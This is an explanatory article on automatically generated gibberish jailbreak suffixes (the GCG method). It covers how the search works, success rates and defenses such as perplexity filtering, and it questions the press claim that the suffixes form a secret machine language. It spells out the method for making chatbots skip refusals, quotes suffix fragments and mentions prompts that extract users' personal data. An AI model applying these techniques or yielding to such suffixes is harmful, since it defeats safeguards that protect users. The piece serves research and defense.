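# Gibberish jailbreak suffixes and the claim that they are a secret machine language

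## How the suffixes are made

An adversarial suffix is text added to the end of a request so that a chatbot will answer it instead of refusing. Many suffixes look like nonsense, with pieces of words, stray punctuation and an occasional phrase that almost reads as an instruction. They became widely known in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a computer search that produces them automatically. The researchers, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, ran the search on small models that anyone can download. Some of the suffixes also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and some journalists and researchers later described them as a secret language of machines.

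### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and each one has a number in a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides about the work, Wang, Zou and colleagues give the example "Tell me how to", which enters the model as 34, 18, 78 and 23. Given any sequence of tokens, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets a high probability and "spoon" a very low one. To write a reply, the software picks the next token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

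Whatever the model has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so the opening of a reply influences the rest. The model does the same calculation for any sequence of tokens, so a row of random tokens yields a full set of probabilities, just as good English does.

Developers train chatbots in stages, as Kolter (2023), one of the paper's authors, explains in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They first train a model to predict the next token on internet text, roughly 10 trillion tokens by Kolter's estimate. They then train it further on more specialised examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I'm not gonna do that." In this later stage, called alignment training, a limited number of such examples is enough to make the model refuse harmful requests in general, including ones that were not in its training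 examples.

Kolter thinks alignment training only covers up what the model learned earlier, without erasing it. But Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that alignment training also reorganises a model internally, so that its harmful answers come to depend on a small and fairly separate set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They too describe the refusals as brittle. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Before 2023 people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, for example by inventing a scenario in which the forbidden answer seemed appropriate.

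### The search

Zou and colleagues needed to turn "make the model comply" into a number that a computer could lower. They chose the probability of one particular opening. If the request is for a tutorial, the target opening is "Sure, here is a tutorial", followed by a restatement of the subject. The number to lower, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply this way:

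$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{target opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

When the target has several tokens, $p$ is the product of their probabilities, each calculated given the target tokens before it. The loss would be zero if the opening were certain, and it rises as the opening becomes less likely. Only the suffix changes, while the request stays as the user wrote it.

Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the answer, for two reasons. A harmful request has many possible answers, so fixing one exact text would be needlessly restrictive. A full answer would also fit only one request, and they wanted a suffix that worked on many. They include a restatement of the request in the target opening because they found it risky to target the word "Sure" alone. A suffix that replaced the request with one for a joke would also make "Sure" likely, but would be useless as a jailbreak.

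The choice relies on the rest of the reply following from its opening, and separate evidence suggests that it often does. Orgad and colleagues count "prefilling" among the strongest known kinds of jailbreak. The attacker does no search, but simply writes the start of a compliant answer into the model's reply, and the model continues from there.

The remaining problem is to find a suffix with a low loss. Trying every possible replacement for every token in the suffix and keeping the best is too slow. Llama, a family of Meta models used as one of the test cases, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so even a four-token suffix allows about 128,000 single-token replacements, and the search needs many rounds.

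Zou and colleagues use gradients to shorten the search. A gradient is a slope, used here to estimate how much the loss would change if one could blend a little of a new token into a given position. A single calculation gives this estimate for every position and every token in the vocabulary. It requires access to the model's parameters, so the search runs on downloadable models. The estimates are unreliable because real text contains only whole tokens. Kolter stresses in the talk that the gradients serve only to draw up a shortlist. The model then scores a sample of the shortlisted swaps with each new token in place. The search keeps the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the cycle from the new suffix.

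The method is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. "Greedy" refers to taking the best available swap in each round, and "coordinate" to changing one position at a time. Kolter calls GCG "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with this kind of information, and very little of it was new. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in almost the same way, but it chose one position before looking for replacements, whereas GCG compares swaps across the whole suffix.

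This harmless example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. The request is "Name a colour", the target is the word "teal", and the suffix has four tokens, each of which starts as an "x".

| Stage | Suffix | Probability of "teal" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x x x x | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| After swap 1 | x x duck x | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| After swap 2 | x x duck ish | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| After swap 3 | }; x duck ish | 0.60 | 0.51 |

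The first swap raises the probability by only three percentage points and the third by forty, yet they lower the loss by similar amounts, about 0.9 and 1.1. The loss is logarithmic, so how far it falls depends on the factor by which a swap multiplies the probability, which is 2.5 for the first and 3 for the third. The search can therefore detect progress long before the target becomes likely.

In the second swap, suppose the shortlist for the last position contained "ish", "pond" and "colour", which gave "teal" probabilities of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 respectively. The search keeps "ish". "Duck colour" would have been closer to English, but the loss depends only on the probability of the target. One can explain part of the result in hindsight, since a teal is a kind of duck and many colour words end in "-ish". The "};" has no such explanation, but the search kept it for the same reason as the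 other tokens.

So we should expect GCG to produce odd-looking text. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about a billion billion different strings, and only a minute fraction of these are readable phrases. Because the search does not take grammar into account, it will end on a readable string only if readable strings happen to lower the loss better than the rest. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a written explainer by Zou, Wang and colleagues that shares its title with Kolter's talk, describes the finished suffixes as "mostly nonsensical".

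Zou and colleagues also chose not to require the suffixes to be grammatical. Earlier research on attacking text systems mostly targeted classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Fooling a classifier with junk proves little, since junk belongs in neither category, so those researchers had to keep their altered text close in meaning to the original. Zou and colleagues suggest that this constraint may partly explain why nobody had built a reliable attack of their kind sooner. Junk is a fair test of a chatbot, however, because a chatbot should refuse a harmful request whatever text follows it.

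Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and it is high for nonsense and low for ordinary prose. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a shared test suite for jailbreaks, a simple perplexity filter limited GCG's success rate to 3% on Vicuna, one of the models that Zou and colleagues had attacked. Nonsense suffixes are easy to detect this way, at least when the search that produces them doesn't also optimize for low perplexity.

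The same procedure works for any target, harmful or not, and an input found this way is called an "optimised prompt". The search can also handle several requests at once by adding up their losses, each calculated for that request's own target opening, and looking for a single suffix that lowers the total. If that suffix also works on requests outside the set, it is called a universal suffix.

### Results on the models searched

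Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open chatbots from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each has about seven billion parameters, and both are now several generations old. Vicuna's developers had trained it partly on ChatGPT's outputs. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the model complies. In this experiment, they counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, which sometimes required human judgement to decide.

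The main result is for universal suffixes, each tuned for one model on 25 harmful requests and then tried on 100 others. They succeeded on 98% of the unseen requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna seems to have been an easy target, since the older AutoPrompt method also reached 98% there, but only 35% on Llama-2. Surprisingly, suffixes tuned on a single request did worse on Llama-2 than the universal one, at 56%.

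In another experiment, Zou and colleagues left out the request, so the optimised tokens made up the user's whole message. The goal was to make the model output a given harmful sentence word for word. This worked for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2. The search can therefore find an input that produces a specific output without containing a request in any ordinary sense.

Later tests on the same models mostly found lower rates. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, which Zou co-wrote, measured 31.8% for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a standardised set of requests and a trained classifier as judge. *JailbreakBench* reported 3% for Llama-2. The requests, the judges and the details of the search all differed from those in the original tests, so these numbers do not refute the original ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the cruder judging methods of earlier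 work, changing how much of the reply the model generates could alone move the success rate by up to 30%.

How the replies are judged matters most. A common shortcut is to count any reply without a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a success, even if it is evasive or incoherent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG on 50 requests and scored the replies both with this shortcut and with a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. They used a shorter search than the original GCG work and did not aim to reproduce its figures.

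On Vicuna, GCG scored 90% by the shortcut and 34% by the stricter judge. Vicuna scored 30% and 24% without any suffix, so by the stricter judge the suffix added only ten percentage points. On Llama-2, GCG scored 34% and 18%, compared with zero on both measures without a suffix. The Llama-2 result is stronger evidence that the suffixes work, because the model refused everything without them, though the stricter judge's 18% is far below 84%. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports only 4.0% on a more recent open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with a fairly small search.

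### Readable fragments

Some of the strings contain recognisable English, which is a little surprising if the loss ignores grammar. In a passage headed "Are the attacks meaningful?", Zou and colleagues show part of one suffix, withholding the rest to limit harm. It includes the words "please reiterate the first sentence by putting Sure", which is close to a plain description of the reply the search was designed to produce, one that begins with "Sure" and repeats the request. They contrast this with attacks on image-recognition systems, where the altered pixels typically mean nothing to a human viewer.

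They report that suffixes tend to show more structure when the search covers several requests and models together, though they call this observation anecdotal and give no count. One plausible reason is that a string that exploits a quirk of one model or request barely lowers the total loss across many, whereas an instruction to start with "Sure" should help with nearly all of them. They also acknowledge that other suffixes have less structure, such as "restored into one sentence grammar using proper colon", which consists of English words but is hard to read as an instruction. They add that the readable suffix may be just one of many that the search could have found.

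Kolter mentions another phrase that kept turning up, "now write oppositely". People had already found by hand that asking a chatbot to give the opposite answer afterwards could get it to comply, and the search found the same trick independently. This can happen even if the loss doesn't reward meaning, because models learn from ordinary text, in which instructions usually precede matching responses. An instruction can therefore make a given opening more likely. In the toy example, "duck" got into the suffix in the same way.

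A phrase that makes sense to a human reader is not necessarily the part of the suffix that makes the jailbreak succeed. Testing this requires changing the words and measuring the effect. It is also unclear how much the strings vary. On the website that accompanies the paper, Zou and colleagues write that automation makes it possible to create "a virtually unlimited number of such attacks", while Kolter takes the recurring phrase as a hint that the space of working strings may be smaller than it looks. Both could be true if many different strings rely on a fairly small number of tricks.

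## What the press, social media and researchers called them

The first reports on the suffixes, in July and August 2023, mostly treated them as nonsense. Some people, including researchers, later called them a "language", but used that word more loosely.

### The first reports

On 27 July 2023, the day Zou and colleagues posted their paper, Metz (2023) wrote in The New York Times that the researchers broke through chatbots' guardrails by adding "a long suffix of characters" to a prompt. Metz did not describe those characters as a language. The Register, a British technology site, ran its article the same day under the headline *You can make top LLMs break their own rules with gibberish* ("LLM" means large language model). A forum user who reposted the article called the strings "adversarial phrases".

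Bloggers used even plainer terms. Willison (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, called the suffixes "attack strings" and successfully tried one on ChatGPT. Four days later, the security writer Schneier, in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, referred to them as "the stuff at the end" of the prompt.

Other outlets briefly explained what the strings do. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could 'jailbreak' chatbots like Bard and GPT* called the string a "command" in its headline and said that it "makes no sense to humans" but "essentially forces" the AI to say yes. Fast Company's *Computer scientists claim to have discovered 'unlimited' ways to jailbreak ChatGPT* said that the "gibberish-looking inputs" cause a glitch. TechRadar's *Researchers prove ChatGPT and other big bots can* said that the string almost disguises the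 request, so the content filters don't recognise it.

None of these theories fits the method very well. A suffix makes a compliant opening more likely but doesn't force it. At a live demonstration in December 2023, Kolter warned the audience that the attack on GPT-3.5 works "about half the time". The model processes a suffix like any other text, so nothing breaks down. The request is hardly disguised if the reply starts by restating it, which is what the search is designed to produce.

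Of the 2023 coverage quoted here, Will Knight's August article for WIRED comes closest to the idea of a machine language. Knight called the suffix an "incantation" that might look like "gobbledygook" but "carries subtle significance to an AI model", which implies that the string means something to the model that people miss. But Knight traced this significance to training on "huge quantities of web data", most of which people wrote, and did not suggest that models had invented anything. The headline, *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*, used the ordinary security term "attack".

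### Buffer overflows and byte code

Kolter gave WIRED a more technical comparison: "The analogy here is something like a buffer overflow." A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for input. Suppose a program reserves room for a 16-character name and never checks the length. If someone enters 40 characters, the last 24 spill into the neighbouring memory and overwrite whatever was there, which might include the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker can then choose extra characters that look like rubbish in a name but that the computer uses as the address of different code.

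The comparison fits because, in both cases, input meant only as data for the program ends up controlling what it does. The attacker also gains a general ability, and Kolter said people can do "many different things" with it.

The comparison to a buffer overflow explains the cause less well. A buffer overflow is a programming mistake that a programmer can fix by checking the length of the input. A suffix stays inside the space meant for input, and the model processes it like any other text, so there is no equivalent check to add. The companies blocked the published strings, but Kolter told WIRED, "There's no way that we know of to patch this."

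Kolter made a related comparison in the December talk when he said that "LLMs' tokens are their byte code and they execute it." Byte code is a compact set of instructions that another program carries out step by step. This seems to be the closest any of the paper's authors came to calling the strings a machine language, but the remark applies to all tokens, including those of ordinary English. Kolter was warning that a model which reads text from strangers is in effect running strangers' code. He also thought it possible that "these weird random sequences mean something", in the sense that treating them as an order to comply might help a model generalise from its training data. That hypothesis is about patterns in the data and doesn't require the strings to be a language.

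### Secret passwords

The comparison to "secret passwords" comes from Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*. The article mentions the European Union's December 2023 deal on its AI Act as a past event, so it came out after the first wave of coverage.

Like a password, a suffix is a short string that can unlock an answer despite having no obvious connection to the request. But a password works because someone chose it and stored a copy to check against, and nobody stored the suffixes in the models. Many different suffixes work, and the same one may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

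Experts quoted in the same article described the strings differently. Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the paper, suggested that the model may be picking up correlations in its training data that people are not aware of. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, said of an older string, which had set off racist output from the model GPT-2, that it was "like gaming the math of the system". Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, who was not involved in the work, was explaining how the search can use gradients on text when he said that a model "doesn't actually speak in words. It speaks in embeddings." An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. Models convert ordinary words such as "please" and "thank you" into embeddings too, so Goldstein's remark is not evidence of a private machine language.

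### Where "language" came in

In October 2024 Matt Burgess reported in WIRED on a different set of machine-made gibberish prompts. Marcus's *When it comes to security, LLMs are like Swiss cheese* reprinted the passage in which Xiaohan Fu, one of the researchers, tried to explain them. Fu's "current hypothesis" was that models learn "hidden relationships between tokens" that go beyond natural language. Fu said it was "almost as if there is a different language" that the model knows.

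*Imprompter* showed that unreadable prompts can make some chatbots act against their users' interests. These prompts are closely related to the jailbreak suffixes. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, notes that the researchers found them with GCG, which Zou and colleagues also used to find their suffixes.

"Language" is a more natural word here than it is for jailbreak suffixes. Fu's team started from a readable instruction and searched for an unreadable string with the same effect, which looks a lot like translation. A jailbreak suffix has no plain-English original, only a target opening for the reply. Still, two prompts can have the same effect without one being a translation of the other. Willison also observes that the strings mix tokens from several human languages, so at least some of the "different language" is made of pieces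 of existing ones.

Fu hedged the claim twice, with "hypothesis" and "almost as if". 9to5Mac left out both hedges when it covered the WIRED report in its *PSA*, writing that the researchers had disguised their prompt "using language understood by the AI but gibberish to the user".

Other researchers also used the word "language". In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) ask whether language models, which understand human languages, "also understand their own language that appears gibberish to us". (This is James Zou, not the Andy Zou of the 2023 paper.) They call such inputs "LM Babel" and also found them with GCG. They raise the idea of a language as a research question, but the name makes it easy to repeat as a finding. By contrast, in *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) call an unintelligible prompt that has much the same effect as a readable one its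 "evil twin", which describes a relation between two prompts and leaves open whether there is a language behind them.

No known article or post from 2023 calls the suffixes of Zou and colleagues a secret or hidden language. Someone may well have used the phrase on social media that summer, but old posts are hard to search. The best-known coverage did not describe them that way. The clearest uses of "language" date from 2024 and refer to optimised prompts in general. Some of these uses are by researchers.

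### An older story about DALL-E 2

The phrase "secret language" was already in circulation because of a June 2022 episode involving DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes images from text descriptions. DALL-E 2 often filled the signs and speech bubbles in its images with gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, fed this gibberish back to the system as a prompt.

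The researchers asked, for example, for an image of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The image included the word "Vicootes", which produced vegetables when used as a prompt. Another phrase, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced birds, and a further phrase from the farmers' subtitles produced bugs or pests. When the researchers put "eating" between the bird phrase and the bug phrase, some of the images showed birds eating bugs. This result is the most language-like part of the evidence because it suggests that the phrases kept their meanings when combined.

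Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that their results were patchy. The bug phrase produced bugs in only about half of the images, the bird phrase sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different style, and reliable phrases were hard to find. Their paper claimed a "hidden vocabulary", and they suspected that the phrases were adversarial examples for the part of the system that encodes text. That part might turn "Apoploe vesrreaitais" into numbers close to those for "bird". Headlines were less restrained, such as Felton's (2022) *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*.

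HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reported that Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tested the phrases in longer prompts. The bug phrase produced sea-related things when he added "3D render" and grandmothers when he added "cartoons". Hilton concluded that nobody had yet found a secret language, but conceded that the bird phrase produced birds every time and that there was "for sure something to this". Daras replied that the phrases were robust in easy prompts but not in hard ones, and that an adversarial attack "does not need to work all the time". This is a reasonable defence of the phrases as a security problem but a poor one of them as a language, since a useful word for "bug" would keep its meaning when "cartoons" is added.

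Another objection concerns tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, points out that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares word pieces with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names for the swift and weaver families of birds. The model may have learned from text about real birds to associate those pieces with birds. If so, the phrase is partly garbled Latin, and Millière warns that the term "hidden vocabulary" may be misleading.

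Millière did not test this explanation on the bird phrase itself, but he showed that the general mechanism works. He joined pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds" into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. Splitting the words without regard to token boundaries worked just as well, so exact tokens cannot fully explain the effect. Made-up names that looked like Latin species names produced images of living things. In each case, the model was responding to a resemblance to words that people already use.

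The AI researcher Bach (2022) disputed the idea that DALL-E 2 was writing in a vocabulary of its own. Bach argued on Twitter that the gibberish in the images changes every time, and that a random string can still point to a consistent region of the model's internal space. In reply, the researcher David Ha, who posts as hardmaru, wondered whether something like the "secret language" also emerges in text-only models. The phrase "secret language" was therefore in use more than a year before Zou and colleagues published their suffixes.

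DALL-E 2 produced its gibberish itself, while an outside search, not a chatbot, assembled the jailbreak suffixes. Two other well-known stories about machine languages resemble the suffixes even less. In 2017, two Facebook chatbots being trained to bargain with each other drifted into garbled English, but they wrote those messages themselves. In the 2025 Gibberlink video, two voice assistants on a phone call switch from English to beeps, but people designed that sound code and published the software that decodes it.

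### Three claims in one phrase

Anyone who calls the suffixes a secret machine language is claiming that they are hidden, that they form a language, and that only machines understand them. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a password is secret but is not a language, and people can't understand the Gibberlink beeps by ear even though the beeps aren't secret.

The suffixes are hidden in the sense that nobody knows a particular string until a search finds it. Any secrecy came from the researchers, not the models. Metz reported that the researchers withheld some of their suffixes.

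Calling the suffixes a language is a stronger claim. The parts of a language have fairly stable meanings, so someone who knows them can build a new message and predict how a listener will take it. Daras and Dimakis at least tried this with their gibberish phrases for birds and bugs. A suffix that works on many requests has not passed the same test, because it may just make the model start with "Sure" each time.

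The claim that only machines understand these strings is true only if people cannot read them and models can. It is doubtful that people cannot read suffixes with phrases like "now write oppositely", and United Nations University's *Strings of Nonsense Convince AI Chatbots to Abandon Ethical Rules* described the strings as "human-readable, mostly", though also "essentially gibberish". Whether models can read them depends on whether a model responds to what a string means or only to statistical associations among its tokens. Saying "machines" in the plural also implies that different models respond to the same string in the same way.

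## Tests of whether the strings work like a language

A language has words with fairly stable meanings and rules for combining them, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" describe different events. It also tolerates small errors, and most readers can understand "Plese name two colurs". If the strings work like a language, researchers should be able to find parts with stable meanings, show that rearranging them changes the message in a predictable way, and alter a letter or a word without losing the whole message.

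Language models can also be sensitive to the wording of ordinary English, so the most useful experiments ran the same tests on readable prompts. Only a few of the experiments used jailbreak suffixes. Most used optimised prompts with harmless targets, such as a sentence from Wikipedia. The searches for prompts ran on open models with at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

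### How much damage the strings survive

Small changes easily break jailbreak suffixes. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed characters in suffixes that GCG had found for Vicuna and Llama-2. Changing 10% of the characters cut the success rate to below 1%. The decline is gradual, however. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) fitted a curve to similar tests on Llama-2, in which the success rate starts at about 30% and falls below 5% once six characters have changed.

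Changing a letter can do more damage than it seems to, because the software may then split the word into different tokens. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) isolated this effect in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* by keeping the text the same and changing only how the software split it, so that "studying" might enter the model as "study" and "ing". The suffixes' success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 52%. Vicuna's win rate on a standard test of ordinary requests fell less, from 54% to 48%. This suggests that the suffixes depend partly on their exact tokens, which a reader cannot see in the text.

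Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before Vicuna received it. The attack's success rate fell to 5%, the same as with no suffix. In most cases ChatGPT reworded the harmful request and ignored the suffix. If the suffix were written in a language ChatGPT could interpret, the paraphrase should have included its meaning. This is evidence against a language that all models share, but it doesn't rule out that Vicuna alone could interpret the suffix.

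Cherepanova and Zou ran a larger test on prompts that were not jailbreaks. In *Talking Nonsense*, they used GCG to search for 20-token prompts that would make Llama-2 and Vicuna output a chosen sentence. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and a collection of toxic statements. The search succeeded for 13% to 81% of the sentences, depending on the model and the source.

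Removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Shuffling tokens broke slightly fewer, but moving four still broke more than 95%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%, but this often meant removing several tokens at once because many of the prompts are full of punctuation.

The prompts may be less fragile than these numbers indicate. Cherepanova and Zou counted a prompt as working only if the model's output contained the exact target sentence, so a damaged prompt failed even if it produced that sentence with just one word changed. An English prompt might also do badly by this standard.

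The search also succeeded for fewer than 3% of targets made of random tokens, and it did much better with short sentences than with long ones. The optimised prompts seem to work mainly when the target is something the model might plausibly have written anyway. English isn't limited in this way, since people can use it to dictate a random string one character at a time.

### Whether the parts have meanings

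*Talking Nonsense* also compares the prompts with random tokens and with natural text. The optimised prompts were about as improbable under Llama-2 as random tokens, with an average perplexity of 11.73 against 11.56. Natural prompts scored 4.10. These figures are apparently natural logarithms. If so, 4.10 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among about 60 equally likely ones. For the optimised prompts the corresponding number is over 100,000, which is larger than the model's vocabulary because the model gave much higher probabilities to other tokens.

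Text in an unfamiliar language could look just as improbable and still have structure. Cherepanova and Zou therefore also estimated conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is given the token before it. Grammar lowers this uncertainty because some tokens tend to follow others. The estimates were 13.08 for the optimised prompts, 13.35 for random tokens and 12.06 for natural prompts.

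By this measure, the optimised prompts are about a fifth of the way from random tokens to English. This is weak evidence of grammar, because the search favours certain tokens, and that alone could lower the number. The 800 prompts also contain only about 16,000 tokens, far too few to learn which of the 32,000 possible tokens tend to follow which others.

The individual tokens are more informative. On average, a prompt shared about two of its 20 tokens with the target sentence, but prompts that shared more were not significantly more successful. One prompt that made Llama-2 write "Thanks for letting me know about the change in this deal" contained the words "change questo deal", and "questo" is Italian for "this". Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the sentences themselves. Some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title".

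"Wiki" does the same job in many prompts, so it comes close to meeting the first requirement for a language. But this is probably because the models' training text included Wikipedia pages, where "wiki" appears near encyclopaedic sentences, and the search used this association that people had created.

### Evil twins

It might only make sense to call an optimised prompt a translation if it matches a whole readable prompt. Melamed and colleagues tested this in their work on "evil twins" by giving a model a readable prompt, collecting 100 of its replies, and using GCG to find another prompt that made those replies as likely as possible.

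To measure how closely a twin matched the original, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D = \text{average of } \left[\log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{original}) - \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{twin})\right]$$

The average is over replies that the model gives to the original prompt. If each reply is as likely after the twin as after the original, $D$ is zero. If each sampled reply is half as likely after the twin, $D$ is log 2, or about 0.7.

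For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", the twin scored 3.7. The prompt that GPT-4 reconstructed from the 100 replies, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored 19.4. With natural logarithms, a score of 3.7 means that a typical reply is about 40 times less likely after the twin than after the original. This is a close match for a long text, because over 100 tokens the difference is only about 4% per token.

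The comparison with GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 was guessing and left out the request for two ways. The twins are also not pure gibberish. The one about soil includes "aerate soil" among pieces of other words. Twins beat GPT-4's guesses 92% of the time when the search started from GPT-4's readable guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens, so some of the English in the best twins may be left over from the starting text.

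The same caution applies to the transfer results. Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins found on Vicuna, starting from GPT-4's guesses, and gave them to other models. GPT-4 then rated how well each reply answered the original prompt, and gave the top rating to 75% of Gemini Pro's replies, 62% of GPT-4's and 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's, compared with 71% of Vicuna's. A model that has never seen the twin about soil can still find the topic in it, so high ratings don't require a shared code. In a separate test within one model family, twins from larger models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker.

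Melamed and colleagues tested whether a twin works only through a few English keywords, in which case replacing its other tokens would have little effect. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for an unknown token and measured the KL divergence between the altered prompt and the intact one. Contrary to the keyword explanation, replacing a token generally changed the replies more in the twins than in the readable prompts, and few of the twins' tokens had no effect.

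The results of their word-order test varied by model. For the Pythia models, a family of open research models, shuffling disrupted the readable prompts more than the twins in nearly every pair. There was no clear difference for Vicuna, and for Mistral the twins were usually more sensitive to shuffling. If the twins followed a common grammar, the results would probably be more consistent across models.

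### Are the twins really so strange?

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) reached a less mysterious conclusion in *Evil twins are not that evil*. Their main experiment used 208 optimised ten-token prompts that made a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters produce particular continuations. They repeated the main tests on five other open models and got similar results.

The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the model's continuation stayed exactly the same. They could remove at least one token from 73% of the prompts, and about a fifth of all tokens overall. They could almost never remove the last token, which often led naturally into the continuation. For example, one prompt ends with "they" and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues".

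Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, but the number of such substitutes varied widely. The researchers call tokens with many unrelated substitutes "fillers". Other tokens worked as keywords and had only a few substitutes, often with similar meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

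Some replacements changed the continuation in a way that makes sense. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt turned "the largest city in Arizona" into the largest city in Canada. In another prompt, replacing "feather" with "bands" turned a single bird into a single band. These changes are the best evidence in these experiments that parts of an optimised prompt contribute their own meanings to the whole.

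But the effect is weak on average. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at the roughly 3% of cases in which replacing a token changed exactly one word of the continuation. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the original token and about 50% expected by chance. The examples also don't point to a separate vocabulary, because the words in them already have these meanings in English.

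After a full shuffle, the continuation had almost nothing in common with the original one, and this was just as true when the researchers shuffled shortened English prompts. Sensitivity to order isn't enough to show that the strings have a grammar, since a phone number also stops working when its digits are rearranged. In a language, someone who knows the rules should be able to predict the new message that a new order produces, and none of these experiments found such rules.

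The two papers on evil twins conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that most of the tokens matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete only about a fifth of them, which fits the finding in *Talking Nonsense* that removing a random token breaks over 70% of prompts. The papers disagree about whether other tokens could replace the unreadable ones.

Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. KL divergence measures any shift in the probabilities of the replies, even if the most likely reply stays the same, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues looked only at the most likely continuation. The placeholder is also unusual input for a model and may itself disrupt the reply. Rakotonirina and colleagues argue that their wider range of replacements gives a more nuanced picture. This seems right, because a token may have good substitutes even if one particular substitute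 fails.

English prompts withstood deletion better. On average, 61% of their tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation, though these prompts were about four times as long and so had more tokens to spare. In both kinds of prompt, the last token was the most important and many of the others were filler. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that the odd prompts work because of how models process text in general, which would mean that no special machine language is needed to explain them.

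### Reading scrambled text

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for the language view. Kolter, who also worked on the original suffixes, is a coauthor. The researchers started with a readable sentence, shuffled its words and inserted some exclamation marks. They then used a search based on GCG to change the string so that Vicuna and Mistral, another small open model, were as likely as possible to reconstruct the original sentence from it. The search therefore aimed to preserve content, which is much closer to what a language does than making a chatbot start its reply with "Sure".

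They then gave the strings to models and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of 100 strings contained facts about invented companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory. Another contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. For comparison, the models also answered using either the original English or the shuffled text that the search had started from. The table gives the average accuracy of five models not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

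| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| String after the search | 80% | 54% |

The search made the strings look stranger to people, but models that had never processed them interpreted them much better than the shuffled text. So some of the extra tokens must help a model work out how the words fit together, and this effect carries over to other models.

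Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 instructions that they had converted into such strings, paired with normal English answers. In head-to-head comparisons, these models won 47% to 52% of the time against models trained on the readable instructions. Training on random tokens in place of the instructions gave clearly worse results overall. Training on converted arithmetic problems raised accuracy on new converted problems to 32%, compared with 21% after training on the English versions. Models can therefore get better at reading this kind of text, which suggests that the strings share something that a model can learn.

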